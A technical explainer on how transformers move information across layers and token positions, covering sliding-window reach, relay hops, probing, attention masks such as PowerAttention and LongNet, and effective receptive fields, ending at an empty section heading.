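# Probing how information moves across layers and token positions in transformers

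## Layers, positions, hops and probes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. The computation therefore forms a grid of token positions and layers, and researchers can record the internal state at each point. They can then investigate which states contain a given piece of the input, such as a password near the start of a long text, and how it got there. Sometimes the route is indirect, with one layer copying the information to an intermediate position and another layer copying it from there to a later position.

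This matters for long-context design because architectures that use less compute let most layers attend only a short distance back and depend on intermediate positions to carry anything older. It also matters for safety because a model may still be able to use text that has left its window. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) gives this safety concern as its reason for studying the question.

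### The grid of states

The vector at a token position is called its residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, information stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. At the bottom of the grid $x_i^{(1)}$ is just the embedding of token $t_i$, the vector that the model looks up for that token. In DeLise and Cromelin's notation, a layer then makes two additions:

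$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at position $i$ into probabilities for the next token. One layer at one position is a cell of the grid.

The subscripts show where information can cross between positions. The attention term at position $i$ contains positions $1$ to $i$, while the MLP term contains only position $i$. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the equations leave out, also works on one position at a time. So attention is, in DeLise and Cromelin's words, "the only operation that mixes information across token positions". Elhage and colleagues analyse a model with no attention layers. It can predict the next token only from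 the present one, so at best it learns which token tends to follow which.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are linear projections of the residual stream. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights $A_{i,j}$ that sum to one, and adds a projection of the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$ to the stream at $i$. The value $v_j$ comes from the whole state at position $j$, which by the middle layers may include much more than token $j$ itself. But a single head moves only part of that state. Elhage and colleagues put the usual size of a head at 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

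### What a position may attend to

Language models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which sets each position's attention weights on later positions to zero. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire input, a fact that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) relies on. Attention with no further restriction is called full attention. Sliding-window attention narrows the mask so that position $i$ may attend only to the $W$ most recent positions, including itself. *DASH* (2026), a paper on designing mixed architectures, points out that the two have the same form and differ only in the mask.

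Narrowing the mask reduces computation and memory use. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that the number of query-key comparisons under full attention grows with the square of the text's length. Memory use also grows. A model generating text computes one new position at a time and stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Under full attention this cache gets longer with every token, but a sliding-window layer can evict entries that fall outside its window.

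Evicting a token from the cache does not necessarily remove all information about it. The remaining entries were computed while older tokens were still within reach, so they may carry information about those tokens. Discarding the cache and recomputing the last $W$ tokens from raw text would remove that information. DeLise and Cromelin's experiments compare keeping the remaining entries with recomputing them.

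Many recent models are hybrids. Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash interleave sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, according to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026). Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three sliding-window layers, each with a 2,048-token window, followed by one full-attention layer. Other hybrids combine attention with recurrent layers. Jamba has roughly one full-attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) distinguishes recurrent layers from sliding-window layers, although the computation for both grows only linearly with sequence length.

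Recurrent layers are an exception to the rule about attention, because they move information between positions without it. In its simplest form, such a layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each position, $h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t$, so information can travel any distance within a single layer. Information from an early position that is found at a late one in Jamba may have arrived this way. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes how Kimi K3, which has 69 recurrent layers and 24 global ones, also replaces the plain residual sum in the equations above with a learned weighting over the outputs of earlier layers. This changes how information moves between layers, but not how it moves between positions.

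Attention weights are a poor guide to this movement, partly because of attention sinks, which are tokens with little content, often the first, that draw a disproportionate share of attention. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also counts strong delimiters as sinks. Sinks arise because a head's weights must sum to one even when no position holds anything useful to it. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, and a gate that lets a head output nothing cut this to 4.8%. Researchers disagree about what sinks are for. Some think a sink is a null position, in which case a heavy weight on it is no sign that information moved. Others think the model stores information there for later use. The causal mask rules out most of this second view for the first token, which can attend only to itself and so cannot hold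 anything about the text after it. A delimiter further along could still store information about the text before it.

### Hops, relays and direct fetches

Take a text of three tokens, a model with two sliding-window layers, and a window of $W = 2$. The first token is "maple".

In layer 1, position 2 attends to position 1 and adds a trace of "maple" to its own residual stream. Position 3 can attend only to positions 2 and 3. It gets nothing about "maple" yet, because every position reads the states as they were at the start of the layer. In layer 2, position 3 attends to position 2 again and copies the trace, so it now holds information about a token it never attended to.

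A hop is a transfer of information from an earlier position to a later one by attention in a single layer. A relay is a transfer that takes two or more hops, and here position 2 is the relay position. If the window is three positions wide, position 3 can also attend to position 1 and pick up "maple" in one hop, which is a direct fetch. The relay is still possible, and both routes can have much the same effect at position 3.

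Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PowerAttention*, describe the general case as a graph. Tokens are the nodes, the mask determines the edges, and the length of the shortest path between two tokens is the minimum number of layers information needs to travel between them. The hops need not be in consecutive layers, because the residual stream holds the information in between, but each hop in a chain needs its own layer. Arora (2022), in *Some intuitions about transformers*, illustrates this limit with a model of 12 layers and 144 heads, which can move information onward only 12 times. Extra heads allow more hops in parallel but do not lengthen the chain. The window and the number of layers therefore determine how far a chain can reach.

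### Probes, and what "decodable" leaves open

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a known label from a model's internal states, leaving the model itself frozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the linear version as

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}})$$

where $h$ is the recorded state, $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ are what the training fits (this $W$ has nothing to do with the window), and $g$ turns the scores into a prediction. In the three-token example one would run the model on many texts with different first words, record the state at position 3 after layer 2, and train the probe to name the word. If it succeeds on texts outside its training set, and does better than its controls, the word is decodable at that cell. Chen and colleagues carried out this procedure across all the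 layers and positions of Qwen2-7B, a 28-layer open-weight model, on texts of about 16,000 tokens that each contained one of six words as a passkey. The resulting grid of accuracies is a probe map.

A probe shows that an outside classifier can extract the information, but not that later layers use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues note, or the probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the label. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes scored well above chance even on a property that varied as random noise, and concluded that models encode some properties incidentally.

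In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer, single-head transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting the right closing bracket requires finding the most recent one still open. A linear probe could estimate the nesting depth at each position (a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth on the harder versions of the task), but deleting the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. They then blocked a single attention edge, from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on long-distance pairs fell by 0.967, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while blocking a random edge lowered it by 0.014.

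"Decodable but unused" slightly overstates that result. When the experimenters intervened on queries and keys instead, the depth and distance directions did help determine where attention went. The result therefore depended on where they intervened, and the models were very small. The gap between decodable and used information also appears in a language model's errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines only trials on which the model chose the wrong candidate. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still picked out the correct answer on 73.9% of those trials, 37 times the chance rate.

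### Two senses of "multi-hop"

The literature uses "multi-hop" in two senses. It can refer to the relay just described, in which information moves between token positions in several attention steps. It can also describe a question that takes more than one fact to answer. "In which country was the author of *Dracula* born?" is multi-hop in this second sense because it takes two facts, that Bram Stoker wrote the book and that he was born in Ireland. "Multi-step question" is a less confusing name for this kind of question.

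Either can occur without the other. A password that crosses several windows needs several hops, but nothing gets combined on the way. The *Dracula* question might need no relay. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as a common site of factual recall, and in principle two MLPs in successive layers could supply both facts at a single position.

A question requires both recall and transport when its steps take place at different positions. If the model works out "Stoker" at one position and produces its answer at another, it has to move the intermediate result between them. The position where the result formed is then a relay position, and it passes on something computed from the input rather than a copy of it. Recall and transport also have to share a limited number of layers, because the model cannot forward a result before computing it.

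The induction head is a small example, which Elhage and colleagues found only in models with at least two attention layers. It continues repeated sequences, so after "A B … A" it predicts "B". One head first copies information about "A" to the position of "B". At the second "A", a head in a later layer uses that information to find the position and copy "B" from it. These are two hops, but the information copied in the first only determines where the second copies from.

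DeLise and Cromelin designed their third experiment to combine the two senses. An instruction defines the secret code as whatever follows a certain marker. After it come filler, the marker and the code, more filler, and the question. The model needs both the instruction and the code to answer. When the first stretch of filler is longer than the cache of 512 positions, the model can no longer attend directly to the instruction when it processes the code, so it can combine the two only if information from the instruction is relayed through the filler.

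### Three claims that need separate evidence

To say that a model relays information is to make up to three claims:

1. A path exists: the mask permits a chain of hops from the source to the cell in question.
2. The information is present: a probe can decode it at that cell.
3. The model uses the path: the relay is what put the information there, or the output depends on it.

The architecture determines whether a path exists, so no experiment is needed to establish one. DeLise and Cromelin call this possible dependence, which does not guarantee that a trained model transmits any particular information. Showing that information is present in a state requires a probe with controls, and showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. In the "maple" example, one could replace the state at position 2 with its counterpart from a run on a different word (activation patching), or block attention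 from position 3 to position 2 in layer 2 (attention knockout), and then check whether the probe's reading at position 3 or the model's answer changes.

The mask determines what the intervention still has to establish. With $W = 2$, a sound probe result at position 3 already implies a relay, because "maple" has no other way to get there, although the output may not depend on it. With $W = 3$, the same result is equally compatible with a direct fetch. In a behavioural test, if a model names a code correctly after the code's own entries have left the cache, some surviving state must have carried the information and the output must have depended on it, but the answer alone does not show which cells were involved.

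## Calculating how far information could travel

Before training any probe, a researcher can work out from the attention mask which cells could hold a given piece of information and which could not because no path connects them to the source. If a probe does well at one of the unconnected cells, the information has leaked in some other way or the experiment contains a mistake.

### The mask as a graph

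Chen and colleagues' graph has one node per token, which is enough for counting hops. Giving each position a separate node for every layer helps show at which layer information could arrive. *LT2* (2026), a paper by Deng, Zhang and colleagues on transformers that run the same layers several times, uses this kind of graph.

Let $(i,l)$ stand for position $i$ after layer $l$, with $l=0$ for the embeddings. An edge goes from $(j,l-1)$ to $(i,l)$ whenever the mask of layer $l$ lets position $i$ attend to position $j$. Under a causal mask, no edge goes to an earlier position. The residual stream adds an edge from $(i,l-1)$ to $(i,l)$ regardless of the mask.

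Token $j$ can affect position $i$ after layer $L$ only if some path leads from $(j,0)$ to $(i,L)$. If all layers share one mask and the shortest route from one position to a later one takes $k$ hops, then layer $k$ is the first layer after which the later position could hold information about the earlier one.

### The reach of a sliding window

The oldest position in a window of $W$ lies $W-1$ back. DeLise and Cromelin turn this into a recursion. If $R_l$ is the greatest distance from which a state can depend on an input token after $l$ layers, then

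$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{l+1} = R_l + (W-1), \qquad \text{so} \quad R_L = L(W-1).$$

Deng and colleagues prove slightly more, namely that the reach has no gaps. Their claim is that the input tokens on which position $i$ can depend after $L$ layers are exactly

$$\mathcal{I}_i^{(L)} = \{\max(1,\ i-L(W-1)),\ \dots,\ i\}.$$

The proof is by induction. For $L=1$ the claim restates the definition of the window. Suppose it holds for $L-1$ layers. The state at $i$ after layer $L$ depends on the previous layer's states at positions $i-W+1$ to $i$. Each of these positions, $j$, depends on an unbroken run of input tokens from $j-(L-1)(W-1)$ to $j$. Neighbouring runs start one position apart, so they leave no gap. The earliest run starts at $i-(W-1)-(L-1)(W-1) = i-L(W-1)$, and the last one ends at $i$. Runs that would start before the text start at token 1 instead. In the "maple" example, with two layers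 and $W=2$, the reach is 2, exactly the distance from position 1 to position 3.

Crossing a distance $N$ therefore takes $\lceil N/(W-1)\rceil$ layers. If the layers have different window sizes, the total reach is the sum of $W-1$ over the layers. In a looped transformer, four passes through one layer count as four layers. These counts apply to a single forward pass over a fixed text. If a model writes a password into its output, the password becomes a new input token and the count starts again from there.

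Published figures often use $LW$ instead of $L(W-1)$. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) give their 32-layer model, with its window of 4,096, a theoretical attention span of about 131,000 tokens, which is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. The formula above gives 131,040 because it counts the window differently. In the paper's text, a position attends to positions "between i-W and i", which makes $W+1$ positions if both ends count, while the diagram's caption allows at most $W$. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) ran the model in a software library that keeps the latest $W-1$ positions in the cache. The current position brings the total to $W$, so $L(W-1)$ is correct for their set-up. $LW$ is exact for DeLise and Cromelin's rolling cache, because they evict the oldest entry only after processing the new token, which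 can therefore attend to 512 cached positions as well as to itself.

An error of 32 tokens in 131,000 hardly matters, but being off by one can change the number of layers needed. Jiang and colleagues list a context length of 8,192 tokens, so the first and last positions are 8,191 apart. The $LW$ formula implies that two layers are enough to connect them, but two layers cover only 8,190 positions, so three are needed. A long reach also doesn't mean that the model uses it. Kannekanti and colleagues placed a passkey outside the window in 92 trials, and the model never retrieved it.

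### A worked example with 64 blocks

For example, in their sliding-window experiment, Chen and colleagues divide a text of 16,384 tokens into 64 blocks of 256, numbered here from 0 to 63, and define the mask in whole blocks. A token can attend to itself, earlier tokens in its block, and the eight blocks before it, so the window spans nine blocks. The passkey is a tenth of the way into the text, in block 6, and the model must answer at the end of block 63.

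The passkey has to cross 57 blocks and can move at most 8 per layer. The furthest block it could have reached after each of the first seven layers is 14, 22, 30, 38, 46, 54 and 62, so it could first appear in block 63 after layer 8 of the model's 28. Counting nine blocks per layer, the equivalent of $LW$, would wrongly give seven layers. Seven would be enough with an ordinary window of 2,304 tokens (nine blocks) that slides one token at a time, but the block mask requires eight because its block boundaries let most tokens attend to fewer than 2,304 positions.

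The grid has 28 × 64 = 1,792 cells. Blocks 0 to 5 come before the passkey and cannot hold it, which excludes 168 cells. Another 175 cells lie in later blocks but at layers too early for the passkey to have arrived. The mask rules out these 343 cells, about a fifth of the grid, and a probe should do no better than chance at any of them.

In this model every position can also attend to block 0, which Chen and colleagues keep visible as an attention sink. Block 0 comes before the passkey in block 6, so information from the passkey can't reach block 0 or use these connections as a shortcut. Only a passkey in block 0 could use them, and it would reach block 63 in one hop.

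An always-visible position can serve as a relay if it comes after the source. Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) designed a mask that uses such relays in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*. Tokens within each block attend to one another, and the last few positions of the block stay visible to all later text. If blocks have 128 positions and the last eight stay visible, a token at position 50 can pass information to position 125 and from there to any later position, which takes two hops however long the text is.

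### Masks that cover more ground per layer

A sliding window connects each position only to nearby ones. Other fixed masks spread a similar number of connections more widely. Chen and colleagues compare them by the number of layers that information needs to cross a distance $N$. The 64-block text, with the passkey still in block 6, illustrates the differences.

One option is to add evenly spaced "slash" tokens, which form diagonal lines in a picture of the mask. Each position attends to a local window and to every $s$-th position before it. Information can cover most of the distance in one jump of some multiple of $s$, leaving a remainder shorter than $s$ for the local window. If $s$ is close to $\sqrt{N}$ and the window has a fixed width, the remainder takes a number of layers proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. In the 64-block text, with a six-block window and slash blocks 16, 32 and 48 back, the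 passkey travels 57 blocks in three hops of 48, 5 and 4.

Child and colleagues, who call this strided attention, made the local window as wide as the spacing, so information can travel any distance in two hops. The number of positions each token attends to directly then grows with $\sqrt{N}$. They also report that on text, which has no regular period to match the stride, a trained network can fail to route information properly through this mask, even though the paths exist.

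Dilated windows skip positions at regular intervals. *Longformer* (2020) notes that a dilation of $d$ increases the receptive field after $\ell$ layers from $\ell \times w$ to $\ell \times d \times w$ without extra computation. However, dilation can leave some positions unreachable. In Chen and colleagues' version, a token attends to every second block in a stretch of 20, so any chain of hops covers an even number of blocks. The passkey could reach block 62, which is 56 blocks away, in four hops, but no number of layers would let it reach block 63 or the other blocks at odd distances, which make up half of all positions.

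*LongNet* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2023) overlays several attention patterns, dense within short segments and increasingly sparse within longer ones. Because segment length and spacing grow geometrically, the number of layers needed grows only with $\log N$. Here too, Chen and colleagues find positions that no path reaches. In their version, blocks attend freely within groups of eight, while every longer-range pattern connects only even-numbered blocks. The passkey could reach block 63 from block 6 in three hops, through blocks 8 and 56. From block 7 it could not reach any later block, because block 7 is the last in its group and has an odd number.

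These dead ends come from giving every head the same mask. *Longformer* varies the dilation across heads, with none in some, and Ding and colleagues shift the selected positions from one head to the next, so that one head can attend to positions that another skips. Calculating reach for such a model requires first combining the masks of all the heads in each layer.

### PowerAttention's theorem

Chen and colleagues' own design, PowerAttention, connects positions whose distance is a power of two: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Their theorem says that in a text of $n$ positions

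1. each position attends to at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ earlier ones, and
2. information can get from any position to any later one in at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hops.

For the first part, the permitted distances are the powers of two below $n$, and there are $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ of them. For the second, take a source $j$ and a later position $i$, and write the distance $d = i-j$ in binary. Each 1 in the binary form stands for a power of two, so

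$$d = 2^{k_1} + 2^{k_2} + \dots + 2^{k_m},$$

where $m$ is the number of 1s. Every term is a permitted hop, and together the hops cover exactly the distance $d$. Since $d$ is smaller than $n$, it has at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ binary digits and therefore no more 1s than that.

For the passkey, $d = 57$, which is 111001 in binary, or 32 + 16 + 8 + 1. Four hops are enough, for instance through blocks 38, 54 and 62 to block 63. The hops can be made in any order, so there are 24 such paths.

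Under this mask, information may need more hops to reach a nearer position than a more distant one. Block 38 is 32 blocks from the passkey but only one hop away. Block 37 is 31 blocks away but needs five hops, because 31 is 11111 in binary. In practice, Chen and colleagues add a local window, which shortens some of these routes. Probe maps should show information arriving in jumps, and theirs do.

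In a text of 16,384 tokens, each position in the pure power-of-two mask attends to at most 14 earlier positions, and information can travel from any position to any later one in at most 14 layers. With a sliding window in which each position also attends to 14 earlier ones, information would need 1,171 layers to get from the first token to the last.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer*, had already proposed the same pattern for forecasting time series. They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 l \rfloor + 1$ layers are enough for position $l$ to receive information from every earlier position. In PowerAttention, any distance beyond the local window that is not a power of two takes at least two hops. The bound that Deng and colleagues state for it must therefore be wrong, because it implies that a single layer reaches every distance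 in the text.

The table compares the masks. Its last column gives the minimum number of layers needed for the passkey to get from block 6 to block 63 under the block settings described above.

| Mask | Layers needed to cross a distance $N$ | Positions that no path reaches | Block 6 to block 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | proportional to $N$ | none, given enough layers | 8 |
| Window with evenly spaced slash tokens | proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ | none | 3 |
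| Dilated window, same mask for all heads | proportional to $N$ | half | never |
| LongNet, same mask for all heads | proportional to $\log N$ | some, such as the last block of a segment | 3 |
| PowerAttention | at most about $\log_2 N$ | none | 4 |
| Full attention | 1 | none | 1 |

### Full attention and hybrids

Under full attention, every later position can attend directly to the source in every layer. Calculating reach therefore rules out only the influence of later tokens on earlier positions. In the 64-block grid, the 168 cells before the passkey stay empty, and any other cell from layer 1 onwards could hold information about it.

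The graph also no longer helps distinguish a relay from a direct fetch. At each of the 28 layers, information can either stay where it is or move forward by any number of blocks. The model can therefore use any of 28 single-hop paths from block 6 to block 63, one for each layer, or any of more than $10^{21}$ paths that stop at some block in between.

In a hybrid, the sliding-window calculation holds up to the first full-attention or recurrent layer, after which any later position could hold information from the source. Muse Glimmer's first three layers have windows of 2,048 tokens, so together they reach 3 × 2,047 = 6,141 positions back, and its fourth layer has full attention. If the fourth layer of the 64-block model had full attention, the passkey could reach no further than block 30 after layer 3 but could reach block 63 after layer 4, four layers sooner than without it. The mask would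 then rule out 123 later cells instead of 175.

The distance an intermediate result can travel is counted from the layer and position where the model computes it. Suppose the MLP in Muse Glimmer's layer 5 produces a result at some position. Layers 6 and 7 use local attention and can together move it up to 4,094 positions forward. Layer 8 uses full attention and can then move it to any later position.

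The position of the full-attention layer also affects what a probe result can prove. If the 64-block model's only full-attention layer is layer 20, the passkey can still reach block 63 as early as the output of layer 8. If a probe with sound controls finds it there between layers 8 and 19, it must have come by relay. From layer 20 onwards, it could have come by relay or by direct fetch. This argument is much more limited in Muse Glimmer, where it applies only to the first three layers and to distances beyond 2,047 tokens.

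DeLise and Cromelin avoided this difficulty by cropping the caches of both kinds of layer in Muse Glimmer to 512 positions, which makes every layer local while the model reads the text. Chen and colleagues instead kept two full-attention layers in every seven when they ran their masks on RULER, a long-context benchmark. Those layers make every position reachable even with the dilated mask, so the RULER scores do not test the gaps that the graph predicts.

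## Estimating how much information survives the journey

A state's reach includes every token with a path to it, however little of that token's information gets through. In a model with 32 sliding-window layers and a window of 100, the reach is 3,168 tokens, but only one path connects a state to the token at that distance, with a hop of 99 positions in every layer. Tokens at half that distance have a vast number of paths to the state. Deng and colleagues therefore distinguish reach from the effective receptive field, which is the set of positions whose influence is non-negligible "once one accounts for softmax averaging and residual connections".

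### Influence in convolutional networks

The idea comes from image recognition. In a convolutional network, each unit computes its value from a small patch of the layer below, so the area of the image it depends on grows by a fixed amount per layer, as reach does. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Luo, Li and colleagues measured a pixel's influence on a unit by the partial derivative, the rate at which the unit's output changes as the pixel changes. They proved that in a deep stack of identical linear layers this influence approaches a Gaussian, a bell curve that is high in the middle of the area and almost zero towards its edges.

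To see why, suppose both layers in the "maple" example average the two tokens in their window. Position 3 then ends up with a quarter of "maple", half of the second token and a quarter of its own token, because two paths lead from the second token to position 3 and only one from each of the others. With more layers, the path counts follow the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve. Wider windows give the same shape by the central limit theorem, because the total distance is a sum of independent steps.

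For $n$ layers that average over $k$ positions each, the standard deviation of the curve is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

The influential region of the receptive field grows with $\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the network's depth, while the theoretical field grows with $n$, so the influential share shrinks as the network gets deeper. In experiments on untrained networks, the influential region grew with depth to the power 0.56, roughly matching the predicted 0.5.

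Training enlarged the influential region. In a network for labelling street scenes, its diameter grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150, still less than a third of the 505-pixel width of the theoretical receptive field. A calculation that assumes untrained weights can therefore be quite inaccurate for a trained model, even when it gets the overall pattern right.

Later papers cite this work for opposite conclusions. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) cites it and gives the "effective receptive field" of $l$ sliding-window layers as $lw$, but $lw$ is the reach. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites it as a parallel for the view that influence grows much more slowly than reach, as Luo and colleagues found.

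### Xiao's argument about sliding windows

In 2025 Guangxuan Xiao applied the same reasoning to language models. *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, a summary from Xiao's doctoral lab, MIT HAN Lab, concludes that the effective receptive field is on the order of $W$ rather than $LW$, regardless of depth. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) works through the derivation in two steps.

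The first step ignores the residual stream and assumes that every position attends equally to all $W$ tokens in its window. Let $P_l(d)$ be the share of a state after $l$ layers that comes from the token $d$ positions back. Then

$$P_l(d) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=0}^{W-1} P_{l-1}(d-j).$$

This is Luo and colleagues' calculation with $W$ in place of $k$. After $L$ layers the standard deviation is about $0.29\,W\sqrt{L}$, where 0.29 is $1/\sqrt{12}$. In the 32-layer example it is 163 tokens, a twentieth of the reach.

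The second step brings the residual stream back as a weighted average:

$$h^{(l)} = \alpha\, h^{(l-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{SWA}\big(h^{(l-1)}\big).$$

SWA stands for sliding-window attention, and $\alpha$ is the share of the state that stays where it is, which the post puts at 0.9 to 0.99. Information from $d$ positions back needs at least about $d/W$ hops, and each hop multiplies it by $1-\alpha$. Hence the bound

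$$P_L(d) \le C\,(1-\alpha)^{d/W}$$

for some constant $C$. If $C$ is 1, the bound falls to 1% at a distance of $W\ln(0.01)/\ln(1-\alpha)$, which is about $1.5W$ for $\alpha = 0.95$ and $2W$ for $\alpha = 0.9$. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. Deng and colleagues accept this reasoning and extend it to masks that cover more ground per layer. They conclude that residual connections can reduce even an exponentially growing reach to a constant horizon.

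### Testing the argument

The first step confuses the width of the curve with its distance from the current position. A convolution in an image network extends to both sides of a unit, so its bell curve has its peak at the unit itself and the standard deviation does measure how far influence extends. The same holds in *SoLA-Vision* (2026), which applies the argument to image models with linear attention. But a causal window extends only backwards. Each layer moves information by $(W-1)/2$ positions on average, and the peak lies at

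$$\frac{L(W-1)}{2}.$$

In the example, the weight is centered 1,584 tokens back. With a standard deviation of 163, about 95% of it comes from tokens between roughly 1,260 and 1,900 positions back, and practically none from the latest hundred. Taken literally, this model would transmit information from far away but almost none from the current sentence. The $\sqrt{L}$ term describes only the width of the band of positions.

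In the second step, the problem is the constant $C$. At each layer, information either stays in place, with weight $\alpha$, or passes through attention, with weight $1-\alpha$. The number of attention steps along a path therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the exact share is

$$P_L(d) = \sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom{L}{k}(1-\alpha)^k\alpha^{L-k}\,U_k(d),$$

where $U_k(d)$ is the probability that $k$ steps, each equally likely to be any length from 0 to $W-1$, add up to $d$. (A step of length 0 is a position attending to itself, so about one step in a hundred is not a hop.) The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the layers in which the steps happen. It grows with $L$, so $C$ has to grow with it.

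The table gives the results for $W = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.95$.

| Attention steps | Furthest possible distance | Share of weight, 32 layers | Share of weight, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19.4% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 99 | 32.6% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 198 | 26.6% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 297 | 14.0% | 22.8% |
| 4 or more | beyond 297 | 7.4% | 39.9% |

The mean number of steps is $L(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.6 for 32 layers and 3.2 for 64. Most paths with four or more steps still end within 297 tokens, because many of the steps are short. The share of the weight that comes from more than 297 tokens back is 0.83% in the 32-layer model and nearly 10% in the 64-layer model, so depth matters if $\alpha$ stays the same.

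With $C = 1$, the formula is not an upper bound because it can underestimate the exact share. For a token 300 positions back, it gives $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, while the exact share is 0.018%. Summed over all tokens beyond 297, it gives 0.45%, while the exact total is 0.83%. *Stacking SWA Notes*, another reader's summary, uses the same powers of 0.05 as the influence left after one, two and three hops. But 0.0125% is the factor for attention steps in three particular layers, and a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible choices of three layers. Together, these choices account for the 14% in the table. Influence also extends beyond 1.5 windows, since about 16% of the weight in the 32-layer model comes from more than 150 tokens back.

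Luo, Li and colleagues had already counted paths this way in *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* (2016), for image networks with skip connections, the equivalent of the residual stream. They note that a network of $D$ residual blocks has $2^D$ paths, and that the influence is a sum of Gaussians with binomial weights. The largest term is about $1/\sqrt{2}$ as wide as the receptive field would be if every path went through every layer. By this estimate, skip connections make the receptive field smaller, but it still grows with depth.

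Xiao's practical point holds in a weaker form. In the 32-layer example, the weight comes from an average of 79 tokens back, which is 2.5% of the reach and less than one window. That figure depends almost entirely on $\alpha$, which nobody measured here. The weighted average is also a simplification, because a transformer layer adds to the residual stream instead of averaging with it, and later layers can amplify a weak component or cancel a strong one.

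### Heads that copy from one position

Before training, a model's attention is roughly equal across the window. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) uses this description and shows that, at initialisation, sliding-window layers make the states of nearby positions more similar than those of distant ones. This similarity falls more steeply with distance when the window is smaller. After training, the attention pattern inside the window can strengthen or weaken the effect.

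A trained head can also put nearly all its weight on one position. The factor $1/W$ then rises to nearly 1, and the head copies from that position with almost no dilution. A chain of such heads could carry a password across many windows, even while information about the average token in those windows is lost.

In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a state retains of the tokens its heads attend to. They trained two-layer transformers on a synthetic retrieval task with 64 tokens per sequence. After the first attention layer, they fitted a linear map from the state at each position to the vector of the token that a given head attended to most, and measured the error relative to the size of that vector. In a model with six heads per layer, the number their theory requires for this task, the error fell from between 0.32 and 0.49 before training to about 0.03 afterwards.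 In models with only five heads in the first layer, the error fell less, to between 0.12 and 0.25.

When the test was repeated for the token with the second-highest attention score, the error in the six-head model stayed at about 0.41, no better than in most heads before training. This is consistent with a theorem in the same paper, which states that the number of parameters the network needs to recover any token other than the most attended one to a given precision grows exponentially with sequence length.

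Yu and colleagues turn this into a rule for tracking information. After each layer, a position holds the input tokens it already had, plus those held by the position each head attends to most. With six heads in each of two layers, the output position can collect at most 48 of the 64 tokens. Recovering the tokens also becomes harder as more of them share one state. On this account, the number of items that have to share the intermediate states limits a relay, and distance matters only through the number of hops.

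The rule does not cover everything attention can do. In another experiment, a model that had to add up the first three tokens learned to give each a weight of one third, and this averaging lost no information the task needed. Yu and colleagues also say that the relevance of these mechanisms to real-world transformers needs further validation. Still, the retrieval result shows that equal attention is the wrong assumption for a model whose task rewards copying.

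Even where attention does average, information with a small weight can still be decodable, because a probe can multiply a faint signal by any number. But this also multiplies whatever else varies along the same direction in the state, including rounding error, so the probe fails if other tokens produce much larger variations there. A contribution of 0.018% might be enough if the model has learned to write the information in directions that other tokens rarely affect. Path weights do not distinguish these cases, because they reduce a token to a single quantity and do not show where in the state its information lies.

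### Following a trained model's attention weights

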